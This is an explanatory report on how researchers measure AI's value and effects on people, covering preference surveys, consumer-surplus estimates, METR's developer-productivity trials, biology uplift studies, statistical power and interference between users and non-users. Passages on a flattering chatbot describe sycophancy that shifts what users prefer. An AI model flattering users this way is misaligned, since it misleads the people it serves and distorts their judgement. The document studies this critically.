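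However, the choices that most deserve deference are those people make after comparing the options and seeing the results, and neither study observed these. Each participant in the flattery experiment saw only one of the two chatbots, so nobody chose between them. A user who gives a thumbs-up may not yet have sent the message or seen how the other person reacts. Researchers could show people both kinds of answer and ask again a month later which one they would rather have had. If most still preferred the flattering one, it would be hard to argue that they didn't want it. But their preference wouldn't show that the flattery was good for other people it affected, such as the friend who never got an apology.

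Even people's real choices can give conflicting evidence about what they want. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who used personalised AI despite the risk of a data leak also bid more than theory predicted for a guarantee against leaks. Their use of the AI, taken by itself, would have suggested that they cared little about privacy.

People's stated opinions can also prove sincere when acting on them costs money. Surveys often find that people disapprove of others who use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on the model.

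### What AI is worth to its users

National accounts record what people pay for AI, but most people use it free or cheaply. *Consumer surplus* is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

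One yes or no doesn't reveal what AI is worth to that person, but the share who accept each amount traces out a curve. The researchers fitted this formula to the answers:

P(accept $p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from $0 to $500. In March 2026, the median was about $11 a month and the mean was $124.50. The researchers multiplied the mean by the estimated number of adult users:

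$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total reached $183 billion in July 2026. More people were using AI by then, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

The mean is far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. The published mean and median imply that about 70% of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $100. The mean therefore depends heavily on the limit of $500, an amount that 12% of people refused. If all of them had required $1,000, the mean would rise by 12% of the extra $500, or $60, and the national total would be about $255 billion. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion. At the low end, Collis reported in slides on an earlier estimate that 44% of users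 would give up AI for a month for $1.

The offers were hypothetical, and people may be more or less willing to give up AI when the offer is real. The respondents also came from Prolific, so the total will be too high if they value AI more than other users do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect such biases to be similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the total. Researchers could check the total by paying some participants and blocking their access, much as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment on loneliness.

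### Products that people would rather nobody had

The survey asks what it would take for one person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. This can give a misleading picture of a product that makes life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, demonstrated the problem with TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked about three situations, each lasting four weeks:

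1. The student leaves the platform while everyone else stays.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave.
3. All participating students leave together, including the student.

Experiments can use real payments to find the lowest amount people would accept to leave a platform. Participants state that amount, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is high enough, they receive it and have to leave. Participants do best by stating their true minimum, because asking for more could make them miss an offer they would have liked, and asking for less could make them leave for less than they wanted.

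| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that users would, on average, pay for everyone to leave together. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for this, as would 46% of Instagram users. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out.

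If a world without TikTok has a value of zero, the averages imply that using TikTok is worth −$24 and being left out is worth −$79. A student who left while others stayed would therefore be $55 worse off, even though the student would prefer TikTok not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. When they repeated the experiment with map apps, where non-users miss out on less, users preferred keeping the product to having everyone lose it. This makes it less likely that the method produced the negative values.

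About half of the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have felt differently from those who took part. The results also leave out people who already avoided the platforms. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that when non-users are included, the average student would pay $43 to have everyone leave TikTok.

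People may be willing to pay for some uses of AI even if they would rather nobody had them. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents of teenagers stated how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child. Raising the share of other teenagers who used AI from 20% to 80% increased the amount by about $11, or more than 60%. But 44% of parents said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI. Among parents who had read that unrestricted AI use could harm mathematical skills, the share was 57%, but they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription. Someone who looked only at what these parents would pay might conclude that they didn't care about the risk.

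The question about a world without AI was hypothetical, so the evidence for a trap is weaker here than for TikTok. The $172 billion could overstate what people gain from the existence of AI in general if many use it mainly to keep up with classmates or colleagues, or understate it if non-users benefit too, for example from faster medical research. A survey could help separate these cases by also asking how much people would need to be paid, or would pay, for everyone at their school or workplace to lose access for a month.

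### When AI changes what people want

All of these methods assume that people have preferences to find, but using AI may change those preferences. Suppose a student would have needed $20 to give up AI for a month. After a year of using it for every essay, she can no longer write well without it and would need $100. A valuation survey would record an $80 gain, even if AI helps her no more than before and she is only worse off without it. In the March 2026 survey, the median value was $36.90 higher among regular users than among infrequent users. This may be because people who value AI more use it more often, or because regular users have come to depend on it.

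To measure such changes directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use a flattering or a blunt chatbot for three months, and have everyone choose between the same pairs of answers before and after. Suppose half of each group prefers flattering answers at the start. At the end, 65% of the flattering chatbot's users prefer them, compared with 45% of the blunt chatbot's users. The 20-point difference is the effect on preferences of using the flattering chatbot rather than the blunt one. If two companies had made these chatbots, each could truthfully report that most of its users preferred its style (65% for the flattering chatbot and 55% for the blunt one).

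Such an experiment can't show whether a company should follow people's original preferences or their new ones. Changed preferences aren't necessarily worse. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but have lost nothing that matters to them. They suggest asking whether people still see the world accurately and act on their own values. This test works well for a false belief but is much harder to apply when the values themselves have changed.

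### Combining preferences that conflict

Even if researchers knew exactly what each person wanted, they would still have to combine those wishes to design one chatbot for everyone. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three styles of answer as follows:

- Group 1: A, then B, then C
- Group 2: B, then C, then A
- Group 3: C, then A, then B

Suppose two thirds of people prefer style A to style B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever style a company chooses, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three styles the same score and predict an even split in every comparison, although the actual split is always two to one.

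The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
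- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Ratings can get around the theorem because they show how strongly people feel, but only if one person's 80 means the same as another's. A company can also let people adjust their own chatbot instead of choosing one style for everyone. PRISM suggests that this would help. Kirk and colleagues estimated that even the best model for Americans would be a person's first choice among four models at most 45% of the time. But personal settings can't resolve disagreements about what affects other people, such as whether a chatbot should help write political propaganda.

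Some organisations have asked the public to help set shared rules for AI. For Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population in age, gender, income and region, proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the website Polis. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, about half of which overlapped with those it had written itself. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so most never voted on most of the statements. They also voted without discussing the statements, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly.

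The results of such an exercise depend on how the organisers count the votes. Suppose Polis finds two groups with different opinions, one containing 80% of participants and the other 20%. A simple count favours the statement with the most support overall. Polis can also multiply the groups' levels of support, which favours statements that both groups accept.

| | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Overall support | Product |
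|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement X wins on the simple count and statement Y wins on the product. Using the product protects the smaller group more, but it also lets that group block a rule that most participants want.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online exercises in which people answer questions about AI and vote on one another's comments. A typical round has about 1,000 participants from more than 60 countries, an average of about 16 per country. That is enough to raise concerns that an American sample might miss, but far too few to show what the people of any one country want.

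## Randomised trials with and without AI

Surveys can record whether people want AI, use it every day and believe it helps them, but nobody can observe how those people would have done without it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some people to get AI and then compare the groups. AI researchers call the trial an *uplift study* when it measures how well people perform a task.

### What a coin flip achieves

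Suppose an AI tool saves everyone in an office exactly 10 minutes on a report. Half the staff like the tool, and they are quick writers who would need 50 minutes without it. The others would need 70. If staff choose whether to use it, AI users take 40 minutes and the rest take 70, so the tool seems to save 30 minutes. If a coin toss is used to assign staff instead, each group has about the same mix of quick and slow writers. The AI group then averages about 50 minutes and the *control group*, which works without AI, averages about 60, so the difference is close to the true saving of 10 minutes.

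The average outcome in the AI group estimates the average of Y(1), the outcome with AI, for everyone in the trial, and the control group's average estimates the same for Y(0), the outcome without AI. The difference between the two estimates the average effect of AI. It doesn't show the effect on any one person, and an average of zero could mean that AI helps half the people and harms the other half by the same amount.

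Random assignment determines only what people are told to do. If a tool saves its users 10 minutes, but a fifth of the AI group never opens it and a fifth of the control group uses it secretly, the measured saving will be only 6 minutes. If the tool's maker changes the model halfway through the trial, the result will be an average over two products. And if slow writers drop out of the control group, that group's average time will be too short and the trial will underestimate the tool's benefit.

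Researchers usually compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they used AI. This *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps the protection that random assignment gives against systematic differences between the groups, but it measures the effect of offering AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to control what help participants could get online. They followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. The researchers supplied the laptops that participants used to go online, and blocked language models on both the laptops and the network for the control group. They also blocked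 email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, though others may have used it without saying so. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

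The main analysis counted the 25 people who left the trial or missed too many sessions as not having finished. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, was 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025.

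The second comparison is weaker than the first in one respect, because the assignment may have affected who kept attending, as with the dropout in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This is possible even though each group had 64 regular attenders. If AI kept some struggling participants from giving up, for example, the AI group's attenders would include more weak performers than the control group's.

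### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Hong and colleagues assigned each person to one group for the whole trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, assigned tasks instead, so each programmer did some work with AI and some without. They ran the trial at METR between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. The tasks were real work on large software projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. The procedure was as follows:

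1. The developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for another programmer to review.
4. After making any changes the reviewer asked for, the developer reported the total time spent.

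The researchers estimated the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it gives S = +19%. The analysis also adjusted for the forecasts, because some tasks are much longer than others, and used logarithms so that a given percentage delay counts equally on short and long tasks.

AI increased the time these developers took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

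Defining the tasks before randomisation was an important strength. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or code updates, which AI can increase without more work getting done. Others had used set exercises. Becker and colleagues cite one in which AI made people 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably appears often in AI training data.

The developers reported their own times and knew when they had AI, which could have biased the results. But they expected AI to help, so any bias from that expectation would probably have hidden a slowdown rather than created one. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

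The trial estimated the effect of *allowing* AI, because developers could choose not to use it. The control condition wasn't entirely free of AI, since search engines remained available. The 246 tasks came from only 16 people, all of whom knew their projects very well. A newcomer who needs the code explained might gain much more.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

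| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more than before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. More developers refused to take part this time because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

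To see how this distorts the result, imagine 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is:

(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 30%

If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps most, 80 tasks remain, and the trial will find:

(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 22.5%

If developers hold back all 40 tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%. The coin flip still works in each case, and the estimate is right for the tasks that developers submitted, but it is wrong for all their work. We can't use METR's 30% to 50% directly in this calculation, because it is the share of developers who held back some tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks they held back.

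When developers abandon tasks after the coin flip, they bias the comparison itself. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI saves 20% on each. The average should be 3 hours without AI and 2.4 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without it falls to 2.33 hours, and AI will seem to make people 3% slower. Adjusting for developers' time forecasts corrects much of this bias, but not if they abandon the tasks that prove harder than they expected. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

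It had also become hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might give an AI agent a job, work on something else for 50 minutes, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. If the job would have taken 40 minutes by hand, it took either 50% more time with AI or 75% less, depending on whether the 50 minutes count.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed METR's public data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then made assumptions that favoured a high figure, namely that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, and got a speed-up of about 20%. Even this isn't an upper limit, because the saving on a single task can be far larger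 than any of these estimates. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2, for example, saves 90%.

### Comparing one AI with another

METR listed six other ways to study the question. One is to have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from keeping particular tasks out of the AI-free condition, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and differences in speed between developers would make the result less precise.

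METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had the same task, which was to speed up a program that gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

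Participants can't choose a task that suits AI, and counting only active human time avoids having to account for what people do while an agent runs. But the trial compares one model with another and doesn't measure how much faster either makes people than working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. The result also comes from a single task whose success a computer can measure, and AI may help less with work that depends on judgement.

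Researchers can sometimes estimate the effects of AI without random assignment by comparing organisations that adopt it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies this method, called *staggered difference-in-differences*, to records from 718 firms. Suppose one firm adopts an AI assistant in March and its output rises from 100 units a week to 120 by the summer. Over the same period, output at a similar firm that hasn't yet adopted one rises from 100 to 108. The estimated effect is 20 − 8 = 12 units a week. This assumes that the first firm would also have gained 8 units without AI, which may be wrong if growing firms adopt AI sooner.

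Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more updates needed revision. A trial of single tasks can easily miss these effects. METR's measure included the time its developers spent responding to reviews, but not the time reviewers spent reviewing.

### Problems that practitioners report

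In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees described nine problems, and the table pairs each with one or more of the remedies they proposed.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real activity | A study of one route to misuse can't rule out the others | Shared libraries of tasks |
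| It is unclear what the control group should have | Programmers already had autocomplete before AI assistants | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| The right people are hard to recruit | Law students stand in for lawyers | Studies of staged product launches |
| People differ in their skill with AI | A complete beginner may gain little until they have practised | Training, or measuring skill beforehand |
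| The model changes during the study | A model starts refusing requests that it used to accept | Fixed model versions |
| AI reaches the control group | Participants cheat or share what they have learned | Blocked websites, separate groups, an amnesty for those who admit cheating |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Their expectations affect how they work | Assessors who don't know, and later statistical checks |
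| Secrecy hides the method | A company doesn't say whether people had a day or a week | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Readers apply results to other models and later dates | A new model comes out after the trial | Clear reference points for comparison |

The interviewees also suggested testing a study on AI agents first, which could cheaply reveal a badly designed task. Some remedies conflict with others. Paying participants for success makes them try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. A few remedies depend on companies, since only the provider can guarantee that a model will stay the same for three months.

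These are the opinions of experienced people, and Paskov and colleagues didn't test whether the remedies work. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although companies run some of the most consequential studies.

### Trials on loneliness and reliance

Readers of trials on wellbeing can easily confuse what the researchers assigned with what participants chose. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation, but let them choose how long to talk. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but lonely people may have talked for longer. A trial could test whether longer use causes these outcomes by also randomly assigning the amount of use, for example 5 or 30 minutes a day.

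In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human–AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned people chatbots that were more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They varied this by adjusting a model's internal activity, so the chatbots differed in little else. Across trials with 3,532 people, a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot appealed to people most, but a month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

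The right comparison group depends on the decision the trial should inform. A company choosing between two personalities for its chatbot needs to compare those two. A lonely person wondering whether to install a chatbot needs to know how it compares with whatever they would otherwise do. The trial that compared a companion chatbot with a daily word game tested only whether the companionship itself helps more than a small daily activity.

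Trials that take AI away from regular users, as Zhao and colleagues did, measure the effect of stopping, which is not necessarily the reverse of the effect of starting. For example, if someone asked a chatbot for help for a year and his colleagues gradually stopped offering theirs, they may not start again within a fortnight of him giving up the chatbot.

Researchers can detect reliance most easily in a final stage where nobody has AI. Suppose students with a chatbot average 80 in practice sessions and students without one average 70. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group averages 62 and the other group 68. If the trial had ended with the practice sessions, researchers would have seen the 10-point gain but not the 6-point loss.

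### How many participants are enough?

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose two groups have n people each, and researchers measure the outcome in standard deviations. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. This gives:

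n = 2 × 2.8² / (effect)² ≈ 15.7 / (effect)²

| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, each of the three versions of the chatbot had about 327 users, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two versions. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 users, enough to detect a difference of about 0.38. Researchers need fewer people if they measure them before the trial as well as after it. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the number needed to 36%, or about 14,100 per group for an effect of 0.02.

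A rare outcome also makes a trial imprecise. Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether people completed three linked laboratory tasks, and only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it did. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size had a reasonable chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. To detect a doubling from the 6.6% seen without AI, it would have needed about 320 people per group.

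Hong and colleagues got more information by recording smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps, but the same people carried on from one step to the next, so these aren't 22 independent pieces of evidence. A model that combined all the tasks estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

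Some researchers think uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the experiment, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The team argues that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead describe in detail where AI helps and where it fails.

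While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Observing a few participants was enough to find this error, which a success rate would not have shown.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls for adequate power, published confidence intervals and, for new causal claims, a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. By the formula above, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more people.

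Variation between people is a poor reason to give up on statistical power, because random assignment is designed to cope with it and larger groups average it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues have a stronger argument about cost, since someone has to watch every participant in a laboratory. A small study can show how AI helps or misleads people, but it can't establish how much AI helps on average, which a government needs to know to judge whether a risk has crossed some threshold.

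### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

If people refuse to give up AI or can't be made to use it, researchers can randomly encourage some of them. In an *encouragement design*, half the participants might get a free subscription or a short lesson, and everyone then does as they like. The researchers compare the two groups' outcomes and divide by the difference in their use:

effect of use = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in share who use AI)

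Suppose 60% of the encouraged group use a chatbot every day, compared with 40% of the others, and the encouraged group is 0.02 standard deviations less lonely. Dividing 0.02 by the 0.20 difference in daily use gives an estimated effect of daily use of 0.10 standard deviations less loneliness.

This is the effect on the 20% of people who use the chatbot because of the encouragement, whom statisticians call *compliers*. Another 40% would have used it anyway, and 40% don't use it even with a free subscription, so the trial doesn't measure the effect on either group. An encouragement design would avoid the refusals in METR's second trial, but it still couldn't measure AI's effect on developers who would never work without it.

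The calculation needs two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the encouragement doesn't put anyone off using AI. The second, which is harder to satisfy, is that the encouragement affects the outcome only through AI use. If the pleasant surprise of a free subscription itself reduces loneliness by 0.01, the difference between the groups becomes 0.03 and the estimate becomes 0.15. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.05 because the researchers divide the difference by 0.20.

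Encouragement also requires a very large sample. If everyone did what they were told, researchers could detect an effect of 0.10 with 1,570 people per group. Here the difference between the groups is only 0.02, so they need about 39,200 per group, 25 times as many. Few research teams can recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do so by offering a feature to a random selection of them. If the encouragement raised daily use by 40 percentage points instead of 20, about 9,800 people per group would be enough.

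### How results age

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. METR published its first trial with programmers more quickly, but those developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced several times since.

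Results go out of date as models improve, but also as people get better at using AI and as companies add it to ordinary software, which changes what counts as working without it. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that readers confuse how much a model helps people today with how much it would help them after a few years of practice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

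Researchers can separate the effect of better models from the effect of more skilful users by including an old model in a new trial. Suppose AI raises a success rate by 10 points in a 2025 trial and by 20 points in a 2026 trial with a newer model. If another group in the 2026 trial uses the 2025 model and gains 14 points, then 4 of the extra 10 points probably come from more skilful users and 6 from the better model. This works only if the participants and tasks are similar in both years and the company still offers the old model.

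The organiser writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model, and perhaps running a continuous trial that recruits new people whenever a model comes out. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, but it divides the participants into smaller groups. With three groups of 51 instead of two of about 76, the confidence interval for each comparison between two groups would be about 22% wider.

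The control group's result may stay useful the longest. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the workflow. If 20% of novices complete the same workflow with a 2027 model, comparing the two rates will give a first idea of how much the model helped. Researchers would still need a new control group to rule out other explanations, such as more skilled recruits or a better-equipped laboratory.

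## Effects that reach people who do not use AI

A trial that compares people with and without AI assumes, often wrongly, that those without it are unaffected by other people's use of it. Someone who writes job applications without a chatbot still competes with people who use one, so harm to that person can appear in the trial's results as a benefit to the users.

### One applicant's gain, another's loss

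Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and researchers randomly give 50 of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The 50 with AI win 8 jobs and the other 50 win 2, so the trial shows a gain of 12 percentage points (16% against 4%). If everyone has the tool, employers still hire 10 people, so each applicant's chance is 10%, the same as before the tool existed.

This is *interference*, where one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. The usual notation, Y(1) and Y(0), leaves out what other people are doing. Adding the share of applicants who have AI, p, gives Y(1, p) and Y(0, p), and three different effects appear:

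| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Having AI when half of applicants have it | Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5) = 16% − 4% | +12 points |
| Lacking AI when half have it, compared with nobody having it | Y(0, 0.5) − Y(0, 0) = 4% − 10% | −6 points |
| Everyone having AI, compared with nobody having it | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 10% − 10% | 0 points |

The AI group gained 6 points and the other group lost 6, so the trial measured a difference of 12 points. That figure is still useful to an applicant deciding whether to use the tool, but a government considering giving the tool to everyone needs the result in the last row of the table.

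The effect is zero only if the number of jobs stays at 10. That number could rise if firms that use AI grow and advertise more posts. Interference can also make a trial understate a benefit. If office workers with a chatbot share its answers with colleagues in the control group, both groups improve and the gap between them narrows.

### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow two terms from research on air pollution to describe how AI reaches people. *Personal exposure* is deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. *Ambient exposure* comes from AI that other people and institutions use. A patient who has never used a chatbot may still wait in an emergency department where an algorithm sets the order of the queue, or have an insurance claim decided by AI, so researchers can't treat non-users as an unexposed comparison group.

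Most methods for estimating effects rely on the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, and Parikh and colleagues argue that AI breaks it in two ways. First, one person's treatment can affect other people, which is called interference. For example, when many people react to something online, an algorithm may change what it shows their friends. Second, a treatment with one name comes in many versions. "Daily use of a chatbot" differs for each user because the chatbot adapts to the conversation.

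As remedies, they propose cohort studies, which follow a large group of people for years, and *emulated trials*. To emulate a trial, researchers write down the experiment they would have liked to run, then search existing records for people who happened to do what each group in that experiment would have been assigned to do. They might compare teenagers who started using a chatbot daily in January with similar teenagers who didn't, and follow both groups from that month. Following people from their first use avoids the common error of studying only established users, which misses people who stopped after the chatbot harmed them. But researchers still have to assume that they have recorded every important difference between those who started and those who didn't.

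Neither design removes interference. If a teenager's new habit also affects her friends, and those friends are in the comparison group, the estimate will be wrong. Parikh and colleagues suggest recording who is connected to whom, so researchers can separately estimate the effects on users and on their contacts. That would be a lot of work, and they say nobody has yet established cohorts that link AI use to health.

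The pollution analogy fits some kinds of AI better than others. The effects of both depend on how long people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, and both call for regulation of ambient exposure and education about personal use. But smoke is harmful at any dose, whereas moderate AI use may help people and heavy use may harm them, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. Pollution is also local, so researchers can compare a smoky city with a clean one, while a single model update can reach millions of people wherever they live. Comparison is easier for AI in hospitals or courts, since some institutions adopt it and others don't. It is hard for AI-generated text and images, which circulate everywhere at once and have no agreed unit of concentration.

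### Randomising groups instead of individuals

Pupils in the same school may share what a chatbot tells them, so researchers can randomly assign whole schools to have the chatbot or not, then compare them. This design, called a *cluster-randomised trial*, assumes that the effects stay inside each cluster. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than pupils without one, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Friends in different classes could still have shared answers, so the effects may not have stayed inside each class.

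Clusters are expensive because pupils in one school resemble each other. If each cluster has m people and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster, researchers need this many times the usual sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 40 schools of 100 pupils and a within-school correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 4,000 pupils provide about as much information as 367 independent ones. Randomising whole regions would capture more of the interference, including competition for jobs, but few countries have enough regions for a precise estimate.

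Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people treated in each cluster. The table extends the example of the 100 applicants, assuming that an applicant with AI is four times as likely to get a job as one without it.

| Applicants with AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI | Gap | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 10% | | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8 points | 10% |
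| 50% | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 10% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 2.9% | 8.8 points | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | | | 10% |

The gap shrinks as the tool spreads, so the tool would look most valuable in an early trial. Only the last column shows that the tool creates no jobs. This design also requires that applicants don't compete across cluster boundaries.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon et al., 2013) describes a well-known trial of this kind, which tested help with finding work rather than AI. The trial randomly varied the share of young job seekers who would get help, from none to all, across 235 local labour markets in France. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, and the programme had very little net benefit. An AI tool for job applicants could easily have the same result, and a trial that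 randomised only individuals would miss the losses to other applicants.

### Roll-outs, bans and outages

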